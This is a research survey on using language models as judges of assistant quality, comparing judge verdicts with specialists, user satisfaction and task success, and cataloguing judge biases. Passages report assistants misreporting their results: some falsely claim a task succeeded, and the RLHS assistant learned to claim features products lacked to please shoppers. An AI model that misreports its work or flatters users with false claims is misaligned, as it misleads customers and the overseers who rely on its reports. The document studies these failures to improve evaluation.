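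The table compares judges with specialists by domain. The rows use different tasks and statistics, so they can't be used to rank domains or judges.

| Domain | Judge | Specialists | Specialists with one another | Judge with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | GPT-4 | 10 | 75% agreement | 68% agreement |
| Mental health | GPT-4 | 10 | 72% agreement | 64% agreement |
| Patients' questions (correctness) | GPT-4o | 6, three per answer | Randolph's kappa 0.74 | Similar to the specialists' own |
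| Physicians' questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 149 | 74–77% agreement on single pairs | Kendall's correlation for the ranking of four systems: 0.47, 0.27, −0.20 |
| Shipping rules | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.79, as reviewers | Accepted 74% and 71% of scores |
| Legal sentencing | Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o | 3 | Correlation 0.64 | Correlation 0.59, 0.45, 0.32 |
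| Dental coaching | Five judges | None | None | None |

### When only one of two answers fixes the problem

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge, recognises a correction when nobody points out the original error. No specialists graded the answers, and much of the material was code, mathematics and logic, but a judge of expert advice faces the same difficulty.

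For the synthetic cases, Gemini 3 Flash planted one error in a good answer. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Either Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, then revised the faulty answer twice, once with a comment explaining the error and once without it. The natural cases came from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, and asked the judge which revision was better.

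| Cases | Model that revised the answers | Number of cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Natural | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Natural | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The results on the natural cases look worst, but they are weak evidence. A language model had also decided which revisions counted as fixed, with the user's comment in its prompt. Its decisions matched human annotation well on the synthetic cases (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the natural ones (0.24), so in many natural cases the "fixed" answer may not have been the better one. The judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision with the comment in 34.0% of the natural cases selected because the comment had helped, and in almost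 the same share of all natural cases (32.5%). The judge may have overlooked the fixes, but the two rates would also be similar if the "fixed" label carried little information.

The synthetic results are more reliable, and an inability to detect the errors doesn't fully explain them. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. Two revisions also differ in wording and layout, and revisions made without the comment contained relatively more style changes, which seem to have interfered with the judge's detection of the error.

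The judge's own ability also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, preferred the fixed answer 88% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed the comment. This is a serious problem for a company whose judge and assistant have similar knowledge, because the judge will tend to miss the errors the assistant can't avoid.

### Giving the judge what a specialist knows

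A judge with a reference answer in its prompt doesn't need knowledge of the field, because it can compare the two texts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested this on statute questions with official answers. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters for 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Two of the researchers, who weren't legal specialists, could rate the answers consistently (kappa 0.88) once they had the official answers and the relevant legal documents.

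In most of its remaining errors, the judge was too strict. Answers that it rejected but the human raters accepted made up 10.8% of the total, while those it accepted but the raters rejected made up only 0.9%. It often rejected correct answers that were less detailed than the official one. As a result, it counted 62.1% of the answers as correct, while the raters counted 72.0%. Adding reference answers may therefore lower a company's measured satisfaction rate too much.

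Complete reference answers are also expensive to write, and a question may have several good answers. A cheaper alternative is to use **grading notes**, in which a specialist writes a sentence or two for each test question on what a good answer must contain or avoid. For the shopper with the rain jacket, the note might be "must say 30 degrees and warn against fabric softener".

*Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes*, by Liu, Zaharia and Datta, describes how Databricks, a data-software company, used grading notes to evaluate its own assistant for programmers. Staff wrote notes for about 200 questions in a few days and labelled the assistant's answers as effective or not. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the assistant, one built on Llama3-70B and the other on GPT-4o.

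| Judge | Share judged effective, Llama3-70B | Agreement with staff, Llama3-70B | Share judged effective, GPT-4o | Agreement with staff, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 71.9% | – | 79.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 96.9% | 74.7% | 98.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 with notes | 73.1% | 96.3% | 81.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.1% | 76.3% | 91.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with notes | 65.6% | 91.3% | 68.8% | 84.4% |

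Without notes, GPT-4 rated almost every answer effective and agreed with staff about as often as a judge that always answered "effective" would. The published figures imply that it identified only about 10% of the ineffective answers from the Llama version and 3% of those from the GPT-4o version. With notes, it identified about 91% and 79%, respectively.

GPT-4-Turbo also agreed with staff more often when it had the notes, but it underestimated the share of effective answers from the GPT-4o version by 10.6 percentage points. Without notes, it had overestimated that share by 12.5 points. A company that uses notes still has to compare the judge's estimates with human labels.

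This is a company's account of its own product. Some of the same people wrote the notes and labelled the answers, which probably raised agreement, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well staff agreed with one another. Both judges are also now old, and a newer one might need the notes less. Even so, a rise in agreement from 75% to 96% is too large to dismiss, and no model can apply a company rule that nobody has written down.

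Structured instructions tell the judge how to apply a specialist's criteria, and their effect depends on the judge and the criterion. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied oil and gas drilling reports, using eight weighted criteria, with the main operation counting for half the score. Detailed instructions from specialists helped models with at least 70 billion parameters, but smaller models misapplied the weights and did worse. Benzine and colleagues recommend having ordinary software add up the scores. For the patients' questions, telling GPT-4o to judge each sentence separately improved its agreement with physicians on correctness when it used a three-level scale, but reduced agreement on relevance, which depends on the whole answer.

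**Source documents** can supply facts that nobody has put in a note. In the shipping study, web search raised the models' scores on looking up a substance's properties by an average of 25 percentage points. Those models were answering questions, not judging answers, so a judge could gain more or less. Search can't find a company's unpublished rules, so the company has to provide them.

References, notes and documents go out of date. A new edition of the dangerous-goods code takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the current edition remains valid for a year after that. During that year, a judge whose reference comes from one edition could mark a correct answer based on the other as wrong.

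## Whether a satisfactory conversation means a completed task

A specialist can tell from a transcript whether an answer is right, but someone has to check the company's records to find out whether a promised refund arrived. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon checked such records for simulated customer service in *GAUGE* (September 2026). In their main test, people were as likely to be satisfied with a conversation that had failed the customer as with one that had succeeded.

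### The set-up

GAUGE examines the release check described earlier, in which a language model plays the customer and the company releases the version that the judge scores higher. The researchers tested 25 assistants, built on models from six companies, on 114 retail and 50 airline tasks from the public benchmark τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers in about 3,700 conversations.

After each conversation, software compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. On airline tasks, it also checks that the assistant gave the customer the required information. These tests are deterministic and don't use a language model. On retail tasks, a language model also checks what the assistant said, but this check changed the outcome in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied.

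The judges used the supervisor and shopper prompts described earlier. Only the supervisor prompt shows the judge the customer's goal and the assistant's operations. Both prompts use a scale from 1 to 7, and a score of 5 or more normally counts as satisfied.

### Satisfied raters, failed tasks

Three lay raters scored 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 matched their scores almost as closely as the raters matched one another (correlations of 0.846 and 0.827, against 0.85). A company that validated its judge only against lay raters would have concluded that either model worked very well.

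The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, but the customer's task had failed in 23 of them (57.5%). It had also failed in 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). The researchers therefore could not tell from the raters' satisfaction whether a task had succeeded. With only 40 satisfied cases, the 95% interval for the 57.5% failure rate is roughly 42% to 71%, so the researchers could have missed a modest relationship in either direction. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back, and none of these scores correlated with success by more than 0.17 in either direction.

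The instruction to rate how being served felt probably widened the gap. It came with the warning "An agent can feel great yet not actually solve your problem". People asked instead whether the problem was solved might have read the same transcripts more suspiciously.

The choice of conversations also matters. The 150 conversations appear to come from a separate set in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran as the assistant in twelve configurations, four of them deliberately impaired. One of the four had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet its average rating was 4.64, almost the highest of the twelve. It rated well because each message seemed helpful until the conversation broke off.

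The crippled configurations otherwise scored low, and nearly all their conversations failed. That alone should have produced a positive correlation between satisfaction and success. Since it didn't, the raters probably preferred failed conversations to successful ones among the eight working configurations. This may be because some requests break company policy, and an assistant that grants them pleases the customer but fails the task. Bodhwani and colleagues don't test this explanation.

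### What the judge can see

The next table compares the failure rate among conversations rated satisfactory with the failure rate among all conversations in the same set. If the ratings are a useful signal of task completion, the first rate should be clearly lower than the second.

| Conversations | Who rated them | Failed, among those rated satisfied | Failed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 read by the raters | Lay raters | 57.5% | 57.3% |
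| 150 read by the raters | Claude Opus 4.8, shopper prompt | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| 150 read by the raters | GPT-5.5, shopper prompt | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| 150 read by the raters | Claude Opus 4.8, supervisor prompt | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| 150 read by the raters | GPT-5.5, supervisor prompt | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| All 25 assistants | Judge with shopper prompt | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| All 25 assistants | Judge with supervisor prompt | 20.0% | 40.2% |

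(For GPT-5.5, which grades about a point lower, a score of 4 counted as satisfied.)

Across the 25 assistants, the supervisor prompt halved the risk of accepting a failure. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed conversation, the supervisor score is higher for the successful one about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the shopper score is 49%, no better than chance.

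The comparison Bodhwani and colleagues emphasise, 57.5% against 20.0%, overstates the advantage because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. On the raters' own 150 conversations, the supervisor prompt with Claude Opus 4.8 still let through failures at a rate of 47.6%, compared with 57.3%, which is a much smaller improvement.

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the improvement to the evidence available to the judge. Without the log of the assistant's operations, even a more capable judge can't tell whether a reported change was made. The most capable models also weren't the best judges. GPT-5.4 completed 77% of tasks when it was the assistant, fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 (82%) or GPT-5.5 (84%), but as a judge it ranked the assistants by task success as well as any of the models.

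The two prompts also ask different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the log from the effect of the instructions. A second test, on mathematics tutoring, suggests that instructions matter by themselves. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165, when the answer is 330. The error was visible in the chat, but a person rated the conversation 10 out of 10, and the shopper prompt produced 7 out of 7. Claude Opus 4.8 with the supervisor prompt gave it 1 out of 7.

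Seeing the log doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The supervisor judge had the log when it missed the unchanged T-shirt order, but it had to work out that an operation was missing, whereas the software could compare the final database with the correct one. The published counts imply that the judge was also strict, scoring almost half of the successful conversations below 5, so the share it accepted would have been a poor estimate of the success rate.

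### Weak information or none?

Even with the shopper prompt, conversations judged satisfactory across the 25 assistants failed less often than average (32.7% against 40.2%). The claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success is therefore too strong for GAUGE as a whole.

The same holds when the researchers changed the model that played the customer. With GPT-5.4 as the customer, the assistant had failed the task in 69.8% of the conversations that the shopper prompt rated satisfactory, compared with 52.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues compare both figures with a target of 20%. But the assistant failed about 79% of all tasks with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Claude, so in both cases it was somewhat less likely than average to have failed when the conversation was rated satisfactory.

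Satisfaction also depended on the customer's personality. Each simulated customer had one of six personalities, including an anxious one and a sceptical one who haggled over every fee. The assistants succeeded equally often with these two (38% of tasks), but their average satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A change in the mix of customers could therefore change a satisfaction rate even if the assistant completed as many tasks as before.

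### Choosing between assistants

The judge's scores were much more useful when averaged over many conversations. With the supervisor prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 assistants in nearly the same order as task success did, with a correlation of 0.94. Across the four judge models, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, despite some self-preference in the scores.

Much of that success came from easy comparisons. The best assistant completed 87% of its tasks and the worst 28%, a difference any sensible judge should notice. When two assistants' success rates were at least 10 percentage points apart, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one higher in only 0.9% of pairs. When the gap was smaller, it did so in 31% of pairs (27 of 87, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%), compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For example, it ranked one configuration of GPT-5.4 second among the 25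 assistants, although that configuration came seventh on task success.

Part of the 31% may be due to noise in the success rates. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points, so when two assistants are 3 points apart, the one with the lower measured rate may be better. Even so, a company can't rely on a judge to choose between two versions this close.

Averaging the four judges' scores left the error at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the scores were too close reduced the error to about 15%, but the judge then gave a verdict on fewer than half of the close pairs.

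Even the shopper prompt picked the better assistant in about 90% of the pairs that were far apart. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a similar pattern with human users of voice assistants. The share of task steps that an assistant completed correlated at 0.87 with users' overall satisfaction, apparently across system averages. This is compatible with the result for single conversations, because an assistant that completes far more tasks will usually please more people, even if one customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that their task succeeded. When systems were close, the one that completed more steps could still score lower for satisfaction. One assistant built on GPT-4o-mini completed 64.1% of the steps and scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.2% and scored 4.43.

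### When people play the customer

The customers in GAUGE's customer-service tests were simulated, and the human raters only read the transcripts. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used in GAUGE. GPT-5.2 was the assistant, and the participants said afterwards whether the task had succeeded.

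Participants called 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check successful, compared with about 67% of those that passed. They also rated efficiency and overall quality nearly the same in both groups. Taking part in the conversation evidently didn't help people detect a failure, at least when they were acting out someone else's request.

Some of the disagreement comes from the check itself. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench requires the final database to match a single correct outcome, so an acceptable alternative counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues add that a pass can mean either a completed task or a correct refusal, and a customer may well regard a refusal as a failure. Later audits also found faulty tasks in the benchmark. Some of the 70.6% were therefore probably real successes. Bodhwani and colleagues don't claim that their database check always agrees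 with a person's judgment of success.

Simulated customers also tend to be too easy to serve. The assistant passed the check in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who give all the details at once and rarely lose their temper. Simulation may therefore inflate the success rate for the same reason it inflates the satisfaction rate.

### Ratings before and after the result

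Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, measured how much a rating given at the end of a conversation changes once the user learns the outcome. They tested nine models as assistants that operate a web browser. The relevant tasks were actions such as ordering food or booking a stay on copies of real websites. GPT-5.6-terra played 44 different users and, still in character, rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 twice, first after reading the assistant's final reply and again after seeing what had changed on the site.

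For failed actions, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39 after the simulated users saw the result. The share of these tasks that they believed were done fell from 56% to 27%.

Part of that fall came from users who had asked the assistant to stop before the last step, for example to show them a draft before sending it. The automatic check counted these requested stops as failures. The second rating did too, because the model playing the user still had the original instruction to complete the task. Li and colleagues examined 343 cases in which an action failed for a persona but had succeeded with the original wording, and separated out the requested stops.

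| Type of case | Cases | Satisfaction at first | Satisfaction after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 |
| Other failures, accurate final reply | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| Other failures, misleading final reply | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 |

Satisfaction still fell by about 0.8 points without the requested stops. Satisfaction also started higher when the assistant had misreported what it did, so an assistant that wrongly says it succeeded may get a higher rating than one that admits failure.

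These ratings come from a model simulating customers. Two human annotators rated a sample of the same conversations and agreed only weakly with the simulated users. The weighted kappas were 0.37 and 0.44 for the first rating and 0.33 and 0.30 for the second.

An earlier experiment found the same effect in people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 participants shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model. The researchers had trained one version on feedback given right after a conversation, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Each participant had to ask the assistant which products met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

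| Assistant trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings are almost identical, although the second assistant misled far fewer people. The first had learned to claim features that the products lacked, since such claims please shoppers until the product arrives. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, and a judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would miss the difference too.

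The size of the drop won't carry over to an ordinary shop, because the purchases were imaginary and the model trained on immediate feedback had in effect been trained to please. But any company that repeatedly adjusts its assistant to raise a satisfaction score is also pushing it to please users, though less strongly.

### Reporting both

Satisfaction is still worth measuring. A customer who gets the right refund after repeating an order number for twenty minutes has had bad service, and no database check will show it. Bodhwani and colleagues accept satisfaction as a valid measure of experience but object to using it as a substitute for task success.

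Assistants also often complete a task without satisfying the user. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of the requests the assistant had fully completed, and rated 25.9% at 3 or lower. Deng and colleagues describe one assistant that earned credit for completing a task but none for meeting the user's needs. Kimi, which asked for confirmation before acting on the same task, earned full credit for both. A company that measured only task completion would not learn why customers disliked the first assistant.

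Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend that a company check both satisfaction and task success before releasing a version. They suggest verifying outcomes on a benchmark whenever the judge, the simulated customer or the range of candidates changes, or when two candidates are close. The rest of the time, they suggest using the cheaper judge. Checking whether the conversation reached its end is simpler, costs nothing and catches assistants that break off halfway. It can't replace the other checks, since 96.5% of failures among the 25 assistants were in conversations that ended normally.

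In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an assistant for a company's referral programme. A judge scored the content and presentation of the answers, not satisfaction, by comparing them with templates based on human operators' replies. It preferred the first version in 74.2% of the pairs that weren't ties. With real customers, though, the second version closed more conversations without a human operator, at 84.4% compared with 78.6% for the first.

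Stoianov and colleagues recognise that a closed conversation may only mean that the customer gave up. They also measured the share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours. This fell from 34.1% to 28.9% when the second version replaced the company's older scripted bot in a larger test.

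## Systematic errors of judge models

Some of a judge's mistakes are random and largely cancel out over thousands of conversations. Systematic mistakes push the verdicts in one direction, so the estimated satisfaction rate stays wrong however many conversations the judge rates. Researchers look for systematic mistakes by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, or by giving the same answer to a different judge.

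### Leniency

A lenient judge model rates unsatisfactory answers as satisfactory. Researchers need human labels to measure leniency, because a high pass rate may also mean that the assistant is good.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, tested how well language models judge feedback on students' code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then labelled all the feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 comments in all, and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it referred to code that the student hadn't written. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback.

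The project's web page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, attributes this pattern to all 14 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The effect on a satisfaction rate depends on how many answers are good:

| Judge | Share judged good if 92.5% are good | Share judged good if 60% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 96% of good answers, catches 25% of bad ones | 94.4% | 87.6% |
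| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 68.9% |

When nearly all answers are good, leniency barely changes the measured rate, and the stricter judge's estimate is further from the true rate. The largest error by any single judge in the study was an underestimate. People found 92.8% of one model's feedback valid, but the judge rated only 75.2% valid. Leniency is more harmful when an assistant gets worse, because the measured rate hardly falls. If the share of good answers drops from 92.5% to 60%, the lenient judge's rate falls by only 7 points.

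A newer judge, GPT-5.4, was also lenient. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model browsed shops' and banks' websites as a customer would and recommended improvements. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each recommendation was useful, and accepted 43% of those that three human experts had rejected. The experts labelled only 43 recommendations, so the true figure could be quite different. UXBench's judges likewise recognised satisfied users better than dissatisfied ones.

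Chowdhury and colleagues added one sentence encouraging conservative judgments to the prompt, and the judge's kappa with the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The researchers compare these figures with a human ceiling of 0.72, but the experts reached that level only after discussing their disagreements, and their own kappa before then was 0.38.

Jain and colleagues tried a veto, which rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges did. This reduced the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback to 2.8 percentage points, from 4.8 with a majority vote. But the veto caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were accurate mainly because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. They would no longer cancel if much more of the feedback were invalid. The researchers also used the human labels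 to choose the threshold of four, so a company would need its own labels to set one.

Giving the judge better evidence seems more promising. GPT-4 passed nearly all of the ineffective answers from Databricks' assistant when it had no grading notes, but caught most of them when it had notes from staff.

### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers a longer answer when the extra words add nothing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

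| Judge | Length bias (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Soumik also cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including all five of these. They correlated the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the two answers, and no correlation exceeded 0.011. The two results may be compatible, since MT-Bench answers differ in quality, which gives the judge a better basis for its verdict, while Soumik's pairs differed in little except length. But correlations so close to zero are surprising, because even a fair judge would somewhat prefer longer answers if they tended to be better. Norman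 and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single prompt.

Newer models gave longer answers better scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then used the same eight to judge all the answers. With the question, judge and answering model held constant, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5 and ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Some of this difference may be deserved, because completeness was one of the five criteria and longer answers often cover more. Without a finished review by physicians, the study could not determine how much.

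If a company's new version writes longer answers, a judge that favours length may report a higher satisfaction rate even though users are no happier, or are less happy. In UXBench, excessive length was the most common fault in the answers that left users dissatisfied. Trendyol's shoppers were satisfied with short replies more often than with long ones, while GPT-4o judged both satisfactory about equally often. Shoppers may have been less satisfied with long replies partly because harder questions got longer replies.

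In 2024, the developers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, adjusted its scores for answer length. They fitted a regression that predicted the judge's preference partly from the difference in length, then removed the length term. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains that this made the benchmark harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. It also describes a 2024 analysis that attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the information they contain. Removing all effects of length can therefore also remove credit that longer answers deserve. A company with some user ratings can instead compare the judge's satisfaction rate with that of users, separately for short and long answers.

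### Formatting

Soumik measured a larger bias towards markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Each judge model compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

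Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judge models that strongly favoured markdown chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. This sample is too small to establish what readers in general prefer, but the gap is large for most of these models.

The effect on a satisfaction rate is probably smaller than in these direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues found that superficial features flipped far fewer verdicts when a judge scored each answer separately. Still, a company that adds bullet points to its assistant's replies should check whether the change alone raises the scores, for example by having the judge score the same replies with and without formatting. It could also strip the formatting from every answer before judging, but the scores would then not reflect real differences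 in readability.

### Self-preference

Many companies use the same model family for the assistant and the judge, and the judge may favour answers from that family. The simplest test is to count how often a judge prefers its own answers, but this doesn't distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5 highly, so most of those preferences were probably justified.

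Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer the same and compared judges:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7 out of eight, while the other judges gave them an average rank of 4.7, a rank bias of about 3 places. The table gives figures for five of the eight judges.

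| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Own score minus other judges' average (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen3.8-27B did so even though it ranked its own answers near the bottom. The best models can't show a large bias on this measure because the other judges also rank them near the top. Claude Opus 5, for example, had an average rank of about 2.0 from the other judges, so its bias couldn't have been much above 1 place.

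A high rank bias could also mean that a judge is right about its own answers and the other seven judges are wrong. But in the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly while physicians ranked them last, so at least one GPT judge's preference had little to do with quality.

A satisfaction rate depends more on a judge's scores than on its rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers much higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, apparently because it is a strict judge in general. A company that used Terra to judge an assistant built on Terra might therefore report a lower satisfaction rate than it would with another judge. If the company compared that assistant with one built on a model from a different family, the bias would favour the assistant built on Terra, because Terra would judge its own answers less strictly.

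**The GAUGE comparison.** Bodhwani and colleagues separated strictness from self-preference by comparing how two judges scored the same assistants:

self-preference = (Claude judge − GPT judge, on Claude assistants) − (Claude judge − GPT judge, on other assistants)

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged 25 assistants on a 7-point scale. GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower overall, and the gap between the judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude assistants than for the rest. With all 25 assistants weighted equally, the gap was about 1.4 points for Claude assistants and 0.6 for the rest. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, produced a similar difference of 0.67 points.

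This calculation shows that the two judges differ, but not which of them is biased. GPT-5.5 could produce the same figure by being too harsh on Claude assistants or too generous to the three OpenAI ones. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked those three first, second and third, ahead of the Claude assistant that completed the most tasks. So it favoured Claude assistants only relative to GPT-5.5, and self-preference didn't decide its ranking. The 0.75 points could matter more for a satisfaction rate, because the Claude assistants' average scores with the supervisor prompt were between 4.7 and 5.0, close to the cut-off of 5.

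Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise yes-or-no criteria stop judge models from favouring their own answers. They used criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the programming tests, most judges wrongly passed their own answers more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to do so for its own answers as for those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, although GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. On the text criteria, the differences were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

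A model that judges its own output may miss errors even if it isn't biased towards that output. If GPT-5 misinterpreted a programming problem when it wrote the code, it will probably misinterpret the problem again when it judges the code. Either way, a company's judge overlooks mistakes that its assistant makes.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for this test, so they used the majority vote of five judges instead. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria about accuracy. This is a concern for satisfaction judges, since much of what they assess is communication.

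### Quality or familiarity?

Several studies have tried to rule out answer quality as the reason judge models favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a separate reference judgment of the same answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores in a regression and still finds that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favour their own answers. Adjusting for answer length barely changed the estimates.

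In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used older open models from four families to test whether familiarity affects judges' verdicts. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family and from models in the other families, but never its own. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

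The researchers then measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each successive token (a word or part of a word). On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

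*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference. In its experiments, models selected existing texts instead of writing them, which removed their own style. The judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for quality and strictness. But telling a judge that it or another model had produced a text changed the score for the same text. Removing a model's own style may also remove much of what makes its text familiar, so the result doesn't refute Awuni and colleagues' explanation.

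Hiding the assistant's name is not an adequate remedy. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the rubric didn't help either. The most direct precaution is to use a judge from a different family, as Chowdhury and colleagues did and as Bodhwani and colleagues recommend for setting cut-offs. A company that moves its assistant to a new model should also check whether the new model belongs to the judge's family, because that alone could raise the satisfaction rate.

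### Order effects

When a judge compares two answers, their order in the prompt can influence its choice. This matters when a company asks a judge which of two versions is better, but it can't distort a satisfaction rate based on answers scored separately.

Showing a judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, tests whether order affects its choices. If order has no overall effect, the first answer should win half the time. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

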